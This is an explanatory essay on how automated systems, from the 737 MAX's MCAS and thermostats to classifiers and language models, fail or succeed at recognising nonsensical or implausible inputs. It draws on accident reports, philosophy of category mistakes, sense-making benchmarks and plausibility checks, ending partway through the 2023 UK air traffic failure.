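# Can automated systems recognise that their inputs do not make sense?

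## Why automated systems carry on when their data are implausible

An automated system takes in data, such as a sensor reading, a photograph or a typed question, and turns them into an action or an answer without a person deciding each case. Some of these data are wrong in ways a person would notice at once, such as a speed no vehicle could reach, a patient born next year or a question about the weight of a Tuesday. Many systems process such inputs exactly as they would valid ones, and the output can look normal. Engineers and computer scientists have worked on this problem for decades under names such as plausibility checking, anomaly detection, uncertainty estimation and abstention.

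### The Boeing 737 MAX accidents

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa. Both aircraft were Boeing 737 MAX jets, a model that had been in passenger service for less than two years. The two crashes killed 346 people, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

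On both flights, flight-control software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading of the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. When this angle grows too large, the wing stalls, or loses lift. The MAX had larger engines than its predecessor, mounted higher and farther forward. Close to a stall, they made the control column feel lighter than US rules allow, and Boeing added MCAS to correct this. According to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA, 2020), MCAS works only in manual flight with the wing flaps up. When the angle of attack passes a limit that depends on airspeed, MCAS lowers the nose by turning the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, by up to 2.5 degrees at 0.27 degrees per second. The aircraft had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of the nose, but the original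 MCAS used only one of them.

The Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau of Ethiopia's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Preliminary Report* (2019) records that both angle-of-attack sensors on flight 302 gave normal values during the take-off roll. Just after lift-off, the left one dipped to 11.1 degrees, rose to 35.7 and then, in three-quarters of a second, reached 74.5. The right one peaked at 15.3. The gap was 59 degrees, the figure Reuters' *Faulty Boeing sensor reading preceded 2019 737 Max crash* took from the later interim report. The Seattle Times called 74.5 degrees far higher than is conceivable, since a plane typically risks stalling before 20, and suggested that a bird may have knocked off the sensor's vane.

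MCAS did not act at first because the flaps were still out. The crew began to retract them about a minute after lift-off, and nine seconds later the autopilot disengaged. Five seconds after that, an automatic nose-down command ran for nine seconds, about as long as a full 2.5-degree movement takes. The aircraft stopped climbing and began to descend. The pilots moved the stabiliser part of the way back with the electric trim switches on the control wheel. About five seconds after they stopped, a second command more than reversed their correction. They trimmed nose-up again, and the first officer called for the cut-out switches, which disconnect the stabiliser's motor. A third automatic command then failed to move the stabiliser.

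By then the stabiliser was well towards nose-down and the aircraft was gaining speed. The first officer tried to trim by hand and reported that it was not working. For about two and a half minutes the pilots held the nose up by pulling on their control columns. The recorder then shows two brief inputs from the electric switches, which moved the stabiliser slightly, so the motor must have had power again. About five seconds after the second input, the automatic system issued another command and the nose went down, eventually to 40 degrees below level.

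Less than a minute before the end of the recording, both pilots said "left alpha vane", a name for the left angle-of-attack sensor. The first officer had mentioned an anti-ice caution three seconds earlier, so a warning about the sensor's heater, rather than the sensor's reading, may have drawn their attention to it. The remark therefore does not show that the pilots recognised bad data that the software could not.

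Lion Air 610 followed much the same course, with a smaller sensor error. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), by Indonesia's transport safety committee, puts the difference between the two sensors at about 21 degrees, from the take-off roll to the end of the recording. The left sensor was a replacement that a repair shop had left miscalibrated. After the flaps were retracted for the last time, MCAS activated more than twenty times in a little over five minutes, and the pilots repeatedly trimmed the nose back up. Shortly after the captain asked the first officer to take over, an eight-second MCAS command reversed much of that trim.

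At one point on that flight the left sensor read 18 degrees and the right one minus 3. A rule that rejected impossible angles would have caught the reading of 74.5 degrees on the Ethiopian flight but accepted the 18, because an aircraft can fly at that angle. The sign that the 18 was wrong was its disagreement with the other sensor.

The House committee's staff rejected any single cause and blamed a series of faulty technical assumptions at Boeing, a lack of openness by its management and grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA. Yet the aircraft already had evidence that one sensor reading was wrong, and the MCAS calculation did not use it.

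The revised software compares the two sensors' readings, and if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time, it disables MCAS for the rest of the flight and lights a warning in the cockpit. Any such threshold allows both false alarms, which flag good inputs, and misses, which let bad ones through. Two healthy sensors on opposite sides of a fuselage never agree perfectly, because each has its own mechanical tolerance and the air flows past them a little differently. A threshold of one degree might therefore shut down MCAS on sound aircraft, while a threshold of 25 degrees would have missed the fault on Lion Air 610. The FAA reports that Boeing derived its value from the sensors' tolerances and normal, temporary differences in airflow.

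The same aircraft has a separate threshold for warning the pilots that the sensors disagree. The message appears only when the readings differ by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds. Before the accidents, it worked only on aircraft whose airline had bought an optional gauge. The two limits need not match, because a needless message in a busy cockpit and a needless shutdown of MCAS do different amounts of harm.

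Missed faults and false alarms can both cause harm in practice. Woods (2025), in *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate*, summarises Rayo and colleagues' re-analysis of eighteen aviation incidents and accidents. They found that when automatic safeguards miss a fault, this can delay or mislead the crew's own diagnosis, and that false alerts can lead pilots to take inappropriate action. A false alarm can also stop a whole service. In 2023, Britain's air traffic system shut down its flight-plan processing over a single plan that broke no rules.

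When two readings disagree, the new monitor can show that at least one is wrong but not which one, so the software disables MCAS instead of switching to the good sensor. If the electronics have already detected a dead circuit in one sensor, the monitor has nothing to compare, and MCAS runs on the other sensor alone. A false reading from that sensor could still activate MCAS, though the redesign would limit it to a single command. The FAA considers such a second, independent failure on the same flight extremely improbable.

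### Checking the form of data and not their meaning

Software checks its inputs, and it checked the 74.5 degrees. On the MAX, each sensor's signal passes through a unit that labels the value "valid" before sending it to the flight-control computer. The label depends on the electrical circuit, so the unit withholds it when a wire breaks or shorts. But if a bird bends the vane or a workshop calibrates it wrongly, the circuit is still intact and the unit sends the wrong angle as valid. The FAA calls such values "valid erroneous" data.

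Most data checks use only the data itself. A program can confirm that a numeric field contains a number, that a date has a day, a month and a year, or that a message has arrived complete. Rejecting an angle of attack of 74.5 degrees requires a fact about airliners, and rejecting a date of birth in the next century requires a fact about people. These facts are not in the data, so somebody has to think of them beforehand and write them into the program as rules. A programmer who never imagined a broken vane will not have written the rule that catches it.

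A reading can be absurd even when its form is valid, so stricter checks of form will not catch it.

### A command for every input

A controller is a program or device that repeatedly turns measurements into commands. A simple thermostat, for example, turns the heating on when the measured temperature is below 20 degrees and off otherwise. If its sensor breaks and reads minus 200, the heating comes on and stays on, because minus 200 is below 20. The thermostat has followed its rule correctly, but the rule assigns a command to every number, including temperatures no living room has ever reached, and has no third outcome for readings that cannot be right.

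MCAS had the same structure with more variables. It compared the angle of attack with a limit that depended on airspeed. Below the limit, it gave no command. Above it, MCAS calculated a stabiliser movement from the speed and the angle. A reading of 74.5 degrees was far above the limit, but the comparison did not treat it as more suspect than a reading just above the limit. In both MCAS and the thermostat, doing nothing is the response to a particular range of measurements, not a sign of doubt about them.

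The original version of MCAS did not treat the pilots' resistance as a sign of a fault. The FAA explains that releasing the electric trim switch reset the system, which then issued a new nose-down command after five seconds if the angle still read high. The record of flight 302 shows these five-second intervals. An observer in the cockpit would have seen strong evidence of a fault in two trained people repeatedly undoing what the software had just done, but the program used their input only to reset itself for the next cycle. The revised version allows one activation each time the angle rises from low to high, and limits the total movement so that the pilots can always hold the nose up with the control column.

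A designer who wants a controller to reject implausible inputs has to add a test separate from the control rule, as Boeing did with its monitor.

### Forced choice in classifiers

The systems described so far follow rules that people wrote. Machine learning systems derive their rules from examples. Such a system uses a model, which is a mathematical function with many adjustable values. Training adjusts those values, example by example, until the model's outputs come close to the known correct answers. A classifier is a model that assigns each input one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "dog" for a photograph.

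The fixed list depends on what *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) calls the closed set assumption, which is that training and testing both use a set of classes chosen in advance and that no other classes exist. The calculations in a model trained on cats and dogs allow only those two classes, even though the people who build it know that other things exist.

For each label the model first computes a raw score, which can be any number, positive or negative. A formula called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of them all. In the notation of *Radial Prediction Layer* (2019), where the scores are o₁, o₂ and so on, the probability of label j is

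exp(oⱼ) / (exp(o₁) + exp(o₂) + … ).

Each probability lies between 0 and 1, and together they always add up to 1.

Suppose that someone shows the cat-or-dog classifier a photograph of an aeroplane. Its training included no aeroplanes, so nothing has adjusted how it scores them, but the calculation still produces scores. Say they are 4 for "cat" and 1 for "dog". Then e⁴ is about 54.6 and e¹ about 2.7, so the probability of "cat" is 54.6 / (54.6 + 2.7), or about 95%, and "dog" gets the remaining 5%. A user who sees "cat, 95%" cannot tell this from the result for a clear photograph of a cat.

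The 95% is the probability that the picture shows a cat, assuming it shows either a cat or a dog. If the model also had an "aeroplane" label and gave it a score of 8, the same score of 4 for "cat" would give a probability of under 2%.

Softmax also discards information that might have helped, because its output depends only on the difference between the scores. Scores of 4 and 1 give 95%, and so do scores of −4 and −7, although the second pair might mean that the model found hardly any trace of either animal. *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2024) gives the example of a photograph with both a cat and a dog in it. The output is 50% for each, which looks like indecision. But the model may have found strong evidence of both animals, and would have given each 90% if the percentages didn't have to add up to 100%. The review's other example is a cactus, which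 the same classifier has to label as a cat or a dog.

A classifier often assigns a high probability to one label even when the input is unlike anything in its training data. It divides all possible inputs among its labels, including regions where it had no examples, and *Towards Robust Pattern Recognition* (2020) traces overconfident errors on outliers and new categories to this division. The last step of a typical network draws straight boundaries between the classes in a space of features that the earlier steps compute. Moving directly away from a boundary widens the gap between the scores in proportion to the distance, so confidence rises even where the model had no training examples. With two classes, a gap of 3 gives a probability of 95%, and doubling the distance gives a gap of 6 and a probability of 99.8%.

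*GIM* (2020) illustrates the effect with a network trained on three groups of points. The network gave high probabilities to large areas that contained no training data. When given points from a fourth group, it assigned them with high confidence to one of the three groups it had learned. The paper concludes that such networks learn to tell the classes apart without capturing what each class looks like. If every picture in a test shows a cat or a dog, a model needs only the features that separate the two to pass, and does not have to represent what makes something a cat.

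The obvious fix is to set a threshold on the probability. *Deep Learning Based Open Set Acoustic Scene Classification* (2020), a paper on recognising places from their sounds, describes answering "unknown" if the highest probability is below the threshold and giving the most probable label otherwise. The threshold must be higher than one divided by the number of labels (50% for cats and dogs), because the highest probability can never fall below that. A threshold of 90% would accept the aeroplane, while one of 97% would reject it along with every real cat that scored 95%. No threshold can separate an aeroplane from a cat if they have the same probability. The paper notes that the method assumes a link between confidence and correctness that does not always hold.

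Another repair is to add an "unknown" label and train the model on examples of it. Two winning entries in a 2019 sound-recognition competition combined such a label with a threshold. The label helps with unknowns that resemble the training examples. But the set of unknown classes is unbounded, as *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* notes, so a developer who collects pictures of aeroplanes and cacti will still have left out other classes.

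### The literal-minded machine

The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, warned in 1950 about literal-minded machines. *Wrong, Strong, and Silent* (Dekker and Woods, 2024) applies his warning to the two 737 MAX accidents. Dekker and Woods describe a literal-minded machine as one that cannot tell whether its model of the world matches the world it is in. "Model" here means whatever a system's design assumes about its surroundings, a wider sense than in machine learning. The machine does what would be right in the world it models, which may be useless or deadly if the real world is different. In the title, "strong" refers to the authority that people have given the system, and "silent" to how little it shows them of what it is doing.

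On flight 302, MCAS's model used the left sensor's reading as the angle of attack. If the aircraft really had pitched up that far, pushing the nose down would have been correct. The cat-or-dog classifier also fits Dekker and Woods's description, although they are writing about automation that controls physical processes. If every photograph showed a cat or a dog, "cat" might be a good guess for that one. Woods extends the warning to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, and argues that the consequences of misbehaviour grow as people give more authority to more capable software. On this description, the fault lies in the mismatch between a system's assumptions and its surroundings. Checking the calculation would not reveal the mismatch, because every step may be correct.

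## What it means for an input not to make sense

Three inputs from the examples so far led to wrong results for different reasons. The thermostat's reading of minus 200 degrees was impossible, the Lion Air sensor's 18 degrees was possible but disagreed with the other sensor, and the aeroplane photograph was a valid image but did not belong in a program for cats and dogs. A check that catches one of these problems can miss the others, so it helps to distinguish them before judging any method.

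| Kind of input | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Malformed | It breaks the rules for writing such data | A date of birth typed as "3#/1990" |
| Physically impossible | The form is right, but the world cannot produce the value | An air temperature of minus 400 °C, which is below absolute zero |
| Inconsistent | It conflicts with other data | A patient who left hospital the day before arriving |
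| Rare | It seldom occurs, but it can | A river at a height it reaches once in a century |
| Out-of-distribution (OOD) | It comes from a different source than the training examples | A dog's X-ray, for a model trained on human ones |
| False | It states something untrue | "The Eiffel Tower stands in Berlin." |
| False premise | A question takes something untrue for granted | "How old is the present king of France?" |
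| Category mistake | It applies a property to a kind of thing that cannot have it | "How much does Tuesday weigh?" |
| Underspecified | It leaves out something the task needs | "Book a table for Friday", with no time or place |

One input can belong in several rows. For example, a temperature of minus 400 °C is impossible, and it is also false as a report of the weather.

An input can be rare or out-of-distribution (OOD) and still make sense. Rare inputs are those that seldom occur. An input is OOD if it comes from outside the training distribution, the source of a model's training examples. A record flood is rare but not OOD if it comes from the same river and the same kind of weather as the ordinary levels in the training data. An X-ray from a hospital with a different scanner may be OOD even if it looks ordinary. Engineers also use "anomaly" more broadly for any input that differs markedly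 from most of the data they compare it with, whether or not it makes sense.

### Category mistakes and failed presuppositions

Philosophers have argued for almost a century about sentences like the one about Tuesday's weight. Gilbert Ryle, who coined the term "category mistake", compared "Saturday is in bed" with "Gilbert Ryle is in bed". He took the oddness of the first as a sign that days and people belong to different categories. Ryle thought such sentences were meaningless rather than false. Ofra Magidor's *Category Mistakes*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes this as the most popular view throughout the debate's history.

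The linguist Noam Chomsky supplied the most famous example in 1957: "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously." Ideas have no colour and do not sleep. Chomsky called the sentence grammatical but meaningless, and used it to argue that grammar is independent of meaning. In 1965 he reclassified such sentences as ungrammatical. In his new theory, the verb "admire" carries a marker that requires a living subject, so "Sincerity admires the boy" breaks a rule of grammar. One problem with this theory is that it needs so many markers. Hebrew has a verb used only for picking grapes, and another for putting on socks but not gloves, so Hebrew grammar would need a marker for being a grape.

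Magidor also gives reasons to doubt that category mistakes are meaningless. "The thing I am thinking about is green" is fine if the speaker has a pen in mind and absurd if she has the number two in mind, yet the words mean the same both times. And "John dreamt that the number two is green" makes sense, which is hard to explain if its last five words mean nothing.

Another account treats category mistakes as failed presuppositions. A presupposition is something a speaker treats as already agreed. "The king of France is bald" presupposes that France has a king. Bertrand Russell counted such sentences as false. P. F. Strawson replied in 1950 that the question of whether they are true or false does not arise, because there is nobody for them to describe.

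Negation helps to tell a failed presupposition from a plain falsehood. Negating "The Eiffel Tower stands in Berlin" produces a true sentence. But "The king of France is not bald" is as odd as "The king of France is bald", because both presuppose that France has a king. Similarly, "The number two isn't green" is as odd as "The number two is green", which suggests that "green" presupposes a subject with a colour. When a question has a false presupposition, a system therefore has to reject the presupposition instead of answering "yes" or "no".

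The false premise that France has a king differs from a category mistake. France has had kings and could have one again, but no change in events would give Tuesday a weight. A fixed table of categories would not capture this difference well. Magidor points out that a philosopher who has said that afterimages, the patches people see after looking at a bright light, have colours can then call one green without sounding odd. A program that allowed colours only for physical objects would reject that sentence. People's assumptions also matter. "The priest is pregnant" sounds absurd to people who assume that all priests are men, but ordinary to people whose church ordains women.

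### Nonsense is not just low probability

People usually distinguish nonsense from impossibility, but not always. *Shades of Zero* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) tested whether all these cases fall on one scale of probability, with nonsense at the bottom. It used 70 descriptions of everyday actions, each with four endings. For example, someone might bake a cake inside an oven (probable), an air fryer (improbable), a freezer (impossible) or a sigh (inconceivable). When 149 people sorted the results, they labelled the inconceivable ones "nonsense" 83% of the time. They labelled the impossible ones "impossible" 63% of the time and "nonsense" 24% of the time.

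A separate group of 50 people rated how likely each event was, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average ratings were 92.2 for probable events, 45.6 for improbable, 5.0 for impossible and 4.2 for inconceivable, and the difference between the last two was not statistically significant. People evidently use something other than judged likelihood to tell impossible events from inconceivable ones.

Hu and colleagues suggest a comparison with type errors in programming. A program can compute the square root of 45, but many programs will return an error for the square root of the word "dog", because the operation does not apply to text. Similarly, a person may be able to imagine a cake in a freezer and conclude that it will not bake, but be unable to imagine a cake in a sigh. The experiments are consistent with this account but do not prove it, because people may also distinguish degrees of unlikelihood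 that are too fine for a slider to record.

The study also examined language models, which learn from large amounts of text to give each possible next word a probability. In five models from the GPT-2 and Llama 3 families, the average probability of the ending fell at each step from probable to inconceivable. A simpler program that only counted word sequences did not reliably separate the four groups. A language model's probabilities therefore carry some information about whether an input makes sense, even though people do not seem to judge nonsense by likelihood.

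### Three hard cases

A river gauge's reading can be correct even if it is higher than any in the gauge's 30 years of records. A flood with a 1% chance of happening in any year has a 26% chance of happening at least once in 30 years (1 − 0.99³⁰), and a thousand independent rivers would have about ten such floods a year on average. A warning system that discarded extreme readings would therefore miss the floods it is meant to report. It would also accept wrong readings from a gauge that has jammed at the river's usual level, because they look typical.

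An ordinary sentence can also hide an absurdity. In experiments by Barton and Sanford (1993), people read about an accident and then said where the authorities should bury the survivors. *Moses and the Ark* (Büttner, 2002), a doctoral thesis on such errors, reports that 60% noticed the problem in one version. Only 17.5% noticed when the question was about burying "the injured" or a similar word, and 23% when it was about "the surviving dead". More people noticed when the accident was a bicycle crash (73% to 93%) than when it was a plane crash (26% to 46%). Every word in the plane-crash question fits the topic, so a check for unusual wording would flag little.

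A sentence that is absurd when read literally can still make sense in fiction or as figurative language. In a children's story, a tree can forgive a boy. A waiter might tell a colleague that the ham sandwich left without paying, meaning the customer who ordered it. Taken literally, the waiter's remark is a category mistake, but it gives the colleague useful information. Magidor notes that listeners often look for another reading because the literal one is absurd.

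An input makes sense for a given task and body of knowledge if a system can use at least one interpretation of it for the task without contradicting that knowledge. This definition fits these cases, but none based on frequency or wording alone does. The flood reading passes, because rivers do sometimes rise that high. The burial question fails, because any straight answer accepts that the survivors are dead. "The Eiffel Tower stands in Berlin" makes sense as input to a fact-checker, whose job includes marking statements as false, but not to a program that plans trips. The aeroplane photograph would suit an aircraft-recognition program but not one that can only answer "cat" or "dog". A malformed input has no usable interpretation, and an underspecified one has several, with no basis for choosing between them.

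On this definition, anyone building a check for sense must first decide what the system is for and what it may assume. If those assumptions are wrong or out of date, the check will reject good inputs, just as someone who assumes that all priests are men would reject a true report about a female priest.

### The sense-making benchmark

Wang, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *Does It Make Sense?*, tried to measure the ability directly. They built 2,021 pairs of sentences that differ by only a few words, such as one about putting a turkey into a fridge and one about putting an elephant into it. In the first task, the system has to pick the sentence that makes sense. In the second, it has to choose which of three reasons explains why the other sentence is absurd. For the elephant, the right reason is that an elephant is much bigger than a fridge, and a wrong one is that an elephant cannot eat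 a fridge. The researchers used pairs because a reader can make sense of almost any single sentence, for example by supposing that the elephant is a toy.

They tested ELMo and BERT, two leading language models of the time. For each word in a sentence, the model estimated a probability from all the other words. With n words and probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the score of the sentence was

(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n).

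The exponent averages over the words, so length alone does not raise a sentence's score, and it gives improbable sentences high scores. If every word has a probability of 0.1, the score is 10 however long the sentence is. The sentence with the lower score counted as the model's choice.

BERT chose correctly in 70.1% of pairs. ELMo did so in 69.4%, rising to 74.1% after further training on common-sense facts. People scored 99.1%, but this figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers rewrote or dropped any item that more than half of the human testers got wrong.

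A year later the task became a public contest with 39 teams, described in *SemEval-2020 Task 4* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2020). The contest had 11,997 new items, 10,000 of them for training and 1,000 for the final test. The organisers added a third task, in which the system writes its own reason and human judges mark that reason from 0 to 3.

| Task | Chance | Best model, 2019 | Best entry, 2020 | People |
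|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the sensible sentence | 50% | 74.1% | 97.0% | 99.1% |
| Choose the reason | 33.3% | 45.6% | 95.0% | 97.8% |
| Write the reason (0 to 3) | – | – | 2.10 | 2.58 |

The organisers warned against reading too much into the high scores. Some item writers had taken ideas from a public collection of common-sense sentences, and the three best systems used it too. Dozens of items followed the same pattern of putting one thing into another. In the training data, words such as "not" and "cannot" were about three times as common in the right reasons as in the wrong ones, so a system could gain marks just by preferring negative sentences.

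Choosing between two sentences is also easier than judging one. Suppose in one pair the sensible sentence scores 50 and the absurd one 80, and in another pair, on a more unusual topic, they score 120 and 200. Picking the lower score gives the right answer both times. But if the system has to judge each sentence on its own, any threshold that accepts the sensible sentence scoring 120 also accepts the absurd one scoring 80. The organisers proposed judging single sentences as a harder future task.

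The systems in the contest could also rely on exactly half of the sentences being absurd. Real inputs come with no such guarantee. If one input in a thousand is absurd, a detector that correctly classifies 97% of absurd inputs and 97% of sensible ones will raise about 31 false alarms for every absurd input it catches.

The contest also covers only part of the first table. The organisers note that "makes sense" can mean "is meaningful", but they use it to mean "obeys common sense". Everyone understands the claim that John put an elephant into the fridge, which is why they can reject it.

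How well models distinguish possible events from impossible ones depends heavily on which sentences are paired. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025) compared sentences about unlikely but possible events with sentences about impossible ones. In one pair, a car is given a parking ticket by either an explorer or a brake. "Brake" fits the topic of cars, while "explorer" does not. Every model tested did no better than chance on pairs like this, and many did worse, giving the impossible sentence the higher probability more than half the time. The models did much better when the impossible word was off the topic, as in a parking ticket from a stamp. In a family of ten models with between 14 million and 12 billion adjustable values, none rose above chance on the harder pairs, whatever its size or stage of training.

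These results suggest that the models' probabilities partly track whether a word fits the topic. That may also help explain the results of Hu and colleagues, whose nonsensical endings, such as "a sigh" or "yesterday", are far from the topic of baking a cake or chilling a drink. The study by Michaelov and colleagues is small, with 154 pairs in English and 57 in Mandarin, and its impossible sentences all have a lifeless thing doing what only a living one can. The models it tested were trained only to predict text, without the further training that turns them into assistants, so the study is evidence about probability as a measure of sense, not about how a current assistant would answer a question about a brake that hands out parking tickets.

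### People also miss nonsense

When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, most people answer "two", although they know that the Ark was Noah's. Erickson and Mattson first studied this Moses illusion in 1981. *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* (Speckmann and Unkelbach, 2020) reports that participants gave the mistaken answer to 52.3% of such questions, even though they knew the facts and had been told that some questions might be unanswerable. The rate fell to 26.5% when people judged statements as true or false. It fell to zero when the name was Nixon, so the wrong name has to resemble the right one in some way.

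Speckmann and Unkelbach tested whether people notice the mistake but politely answer the question they think the researcher meant. They offered "can't say" as a possible answer to every question, and their 98 students still gave the mistaken answer to 49% of the trick questions. In an online repeat with 200 people, the option read "This question can't be answered in this form", and the rate was 52.6%. Leaving out the questions on which people did not know the facts lowered the rate by only about two percentage points. Money also made little difference. Students who could earn up to €12 for correct answers, and lost 30 cents for each wrong one, gave the mistaken answer to an average of 8.05 of 20 trick questions, compared with 9.58 for students without the incentive.

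Other experiments found lower rates. Büttner lists rates of 24% to 35% from Reder and Kusbit (1991), who told people to take the questions literally. In a French study by Brédart and Modolo (1988), the rate was 34.1% when the sentence drew attention to another word, and 9.2% when it drew attention to the wrong name, as in "It was Moses who …".

People catch somewhat more trick questions when they have time to think. In *Moses illusions, fast and slow* (Beucler, Voudouri and De Neys, 2025), 100 people answered questions within five seconds while remembering a pattern of crosses, then answered again with no time limit. They caught 20.4% of the trick questions at first and 35.9% after reflection, and answered about 90% of the sound questions correctly both times. Even in the first round, people were less confident when they fell for a trick question than when they answered a sound one.

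Greater suspicion can also cause errors on sound inputs. Song and Schwarz, in *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions* (2008), found that people caught more trick questions when the questions were printed in a hard-to-read font, but also gave fewer correct answers to a sound question. The 737 MAX's threshold involves the same trade-off between misses and false alarms.

One explanation of the illusion is that people compare a question with their memory only roughly and accept a close enough match. They overlook "Moses" because they associate the name with the Bible and the Ark, much as "brake" was associated with cars in the sentences that misled the language models, though the mechanisms may be quite different. On the benchmark, people choose correctly in 99% of pairs when they know that one sentence is absurd, but they miss about half of the absurdities in a list of quiz questions.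 A high score on pairs therefore does not show that a person or a machine would notice the same kind of problem without being told to compare.

### Detecting, locating and responding

The people who answered "two" with reduced confidence may have half noticed a problem, but they still answered wrongly. Handling nonsense involves three separate tasks. *Detecting* it means noticing that something is wrong with the input. *Locating* it means finding what is wrong, such as the name "Moses" or the left-hand sensor. *Responding* means acting suitably, for example by rejecting the input, asking for a missing detail, passing the case to a person, or explaining that Noah took the animals, two of each.

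A system can manage one of these tasks and fail at another. In the 2019 test by Wang and colleagues, ELMo picked the sensible sentence 69.4% of the time but chose the right reason only 33.4% of the time, which is what guessing would achieve. The revised MCAS detects that its sensors disagree and suitably shuts down, without locating the faulty sensor. The right response also depends on the purpose. The waiter's colleague should go after the customer, while a program that reads restaurant bills might do better to ask which customer the waiter means.

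## Hand-written checks that reject impossible data

The oldest way to catch bad data is to have an expert write rules for what cannot happen and have the program test the data against them. Engineers call these rules plausibility checks. Unlike a check of the data's format, they use facts from outside the data.

### Rules for single values and for combinations

The simplest rule is a range limit. A heating controller might reject any room temperature below −30 °C or above 60 °C. It would then reject the broken thermostat's −200 °C and could switch to a safe setting instead of heating the room indefinitely. The rule takes one line of code, and when it rejects a reading, anyone can see why. But it accepts every wrong value between −30 °C and 60 °C.

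A limit on the rate of change catches some wrong readings that are within the allowed range. If a thermometer reads 20 degrees at noon and 45 a minute later, both values are in range, but no ordinary heater warms a room that fast. A fire might, so this rule would be bad for a fire alarm. A rate limit could have caught the left sensor's sudden jump on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302. It would have missed the fault on Lion Air 610, because when a sensor always reads too high by the same amount, its readings still rise and fall at a normal speed. A rate limit also catches a jump only once. If the broken sensor then stays at its new value, later readings show no change, so the program has to record that the sensor is faulty.

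Other rules check whether related quantities are consistent. If 50 litres of water a minute flow into a tank and 30 flow out, the tank must gain 20 litres a minute. If the level gauge shows no rise, the gauge or one of the two flow meters is wrong, or the tank is leaking, even though each reading looks normal by itself. Similarly, the items on an invoice must add up to its total. A failed check shows that the numbers conflict, but not which of them is wrong.

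### Two sensors and three

Suppose two thermometers in the same room read 20 and 35 degrees. The second may be reading 15 degrees too high, or the first 15 degrees too low. Both cases produce the same two numbers, so no calculation on those numbers alone can show which thermometer is wrong. This is why the revised MCAS shuts down when its sensors disagree. Sometimes another rule can identify the faulty sensor. If the second thermometer read 200 degrees, for example, a range limit would reject its reading.

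A third thermometer reads 21. If at most one of the three is faulty, it must be the one that reads 35, because if 35 were correct, both of the others would be wrong. This method is called majority voting. Working sensors rarely agree exactly, so a common version takes the middle value, here 21. If the faulty sensor read 1,000, the middle value would still be 21, but the average would be 347. One faulty sensor out of three cannot move the middle value outside the range of the two good ones.

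The argument holds only if no more than one sensor has failed. If two of the three thermometers hang above the same radiator and both read 35, the vote rejects the good one. Outvoting two faulty sensors takes five sensors in total, and outvoting *f* faulty sensors takes 2*f* + 1. Extra sensors help only if they do not all fail for the same reason.

### Malaysia Airlines flight 124

On 1 August 2005, a Boeing 777 flying from Perth to Kuala Lumpur was climbing through about 38,000 feet when its display showed it approaching its maximum speed and its stall speed at the same time. The nose pitched up, the aircraft climbed to about 41,000 feet, and its indicated airspeed fell from 270 to 158 knots. The captain disconnected the autopilot, flew by hand and returned safely to Perth.

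The Australian Transport Safety Bureau traced the false data to a unit with six accelerometers. According to the ATSB's *In-flight upset event, 240 km north-west of Perth, WA* (2007), accelerometer 5 had failed in June 2001. Most failed accelerometers output zero, but this one produced high values. The unit's software detected the fault and excluded the sensor, as its designers intended.

The exclusion was lost when the unit restarted. The aircraft's maintenance computer had a record of the failure, but the unit's software did not check that record when it started up. This did no harm until accelerometer 6 failed, about a second before the upset. The software correctly excluded number 6, but at the same moment it started using number 5 in the calculation again.

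Every version of the software up to then contained this error. In one early version, other functions happened to suppress its effect, but a revision in December 1998 exposed it again. From that revision on, the software could also readmit a component after a passing fault if no further fault appeared. This rule is reasonable because a brief glitch need not mean that a sensor is broken, but it makes a reliable record of permanent failures more important. The manufacturers' tests never included a failure with high output followed by a restart and a second failure. Two accelerometers had failed in the same type of unit on four other occasions, without any reported bad output.

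In a second check, the flight computer compared the unit's values with those from an independent backup and used a middle value. Analysis and testing during development had indicated that the errors this check guarded against could not occur, but Boeing kept it, and the ATSB found that it prevented a more severe upset.

The system's fault tolerance also hid faults from the crew. Johnson and Holloway, in *The Dangers of Failure Masking in Fault-Tolerant Software*, note that the first failure produced a message for maintenance staff but no warning to the crew, so nobody had to replace the unit. Boeing told investigators that airlines decided whether to replace it on economic grounds, not safety grounds. Boeing had also given 777 crews no checklist for unreliable airspeed, because the design was supposed to make one unnecessary. Johnson and Holloway want crews to have some view of the faults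 that the software is working around, though they do not argue against redundancy.

Engineers often add a missing check only after an accident or a near miss. *In-flight upset*, the ATSB's report on an Airbus A330 that pitched down off Western Australia in 2008, lists three known cases of the underlying failure in more than 128 million hours of operation. The manufacturer of the faulty air-data unit has since improved detection of such errors.

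### The British air traffic failure of 28 August 2023

NATS, the company that controls air traffic over the UK, uses a program called FPRSA-R to prepare flight plans for its controllers. On a busy public holiday in 2023, the plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris stopped both the program and its backup. The plan fully complied with the international standard, according to the *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), commissioned by the UK's aviation regulator, the CAA.

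A flight plan lists waypoints, which are named points along the route. This one had passed through Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, whose system added many extra waypoints. The file that reached NATS contained both the airline's original route and the longer list. To find the part of the route in UK airspace, FPRSA-R identified the entry point, APSOV, and then looked for an exit point that appeared in both lists.

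The first two candidates, SITET and ETRAT, were only in the longer list. The third was DVL, the code for Deauville in northern France. Deauville was not in the original route either, but the route did contain the code DVL, because it also stands for Devil's Lake in North Dakota, which the aircraft would pass on its way across America. The program compared only the codes, so it accepted DVL as the exit.

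In the original route, DVL came long before APSOV, so the program had calculated that the flight would leave UK airspace before entering it. The file held enough information to avoid the mistake. The copy in NATS's investigation report gives estimated times of 05:38 for Devil's Lake, 11:32 for APSOV and 12:36 for Deauville.

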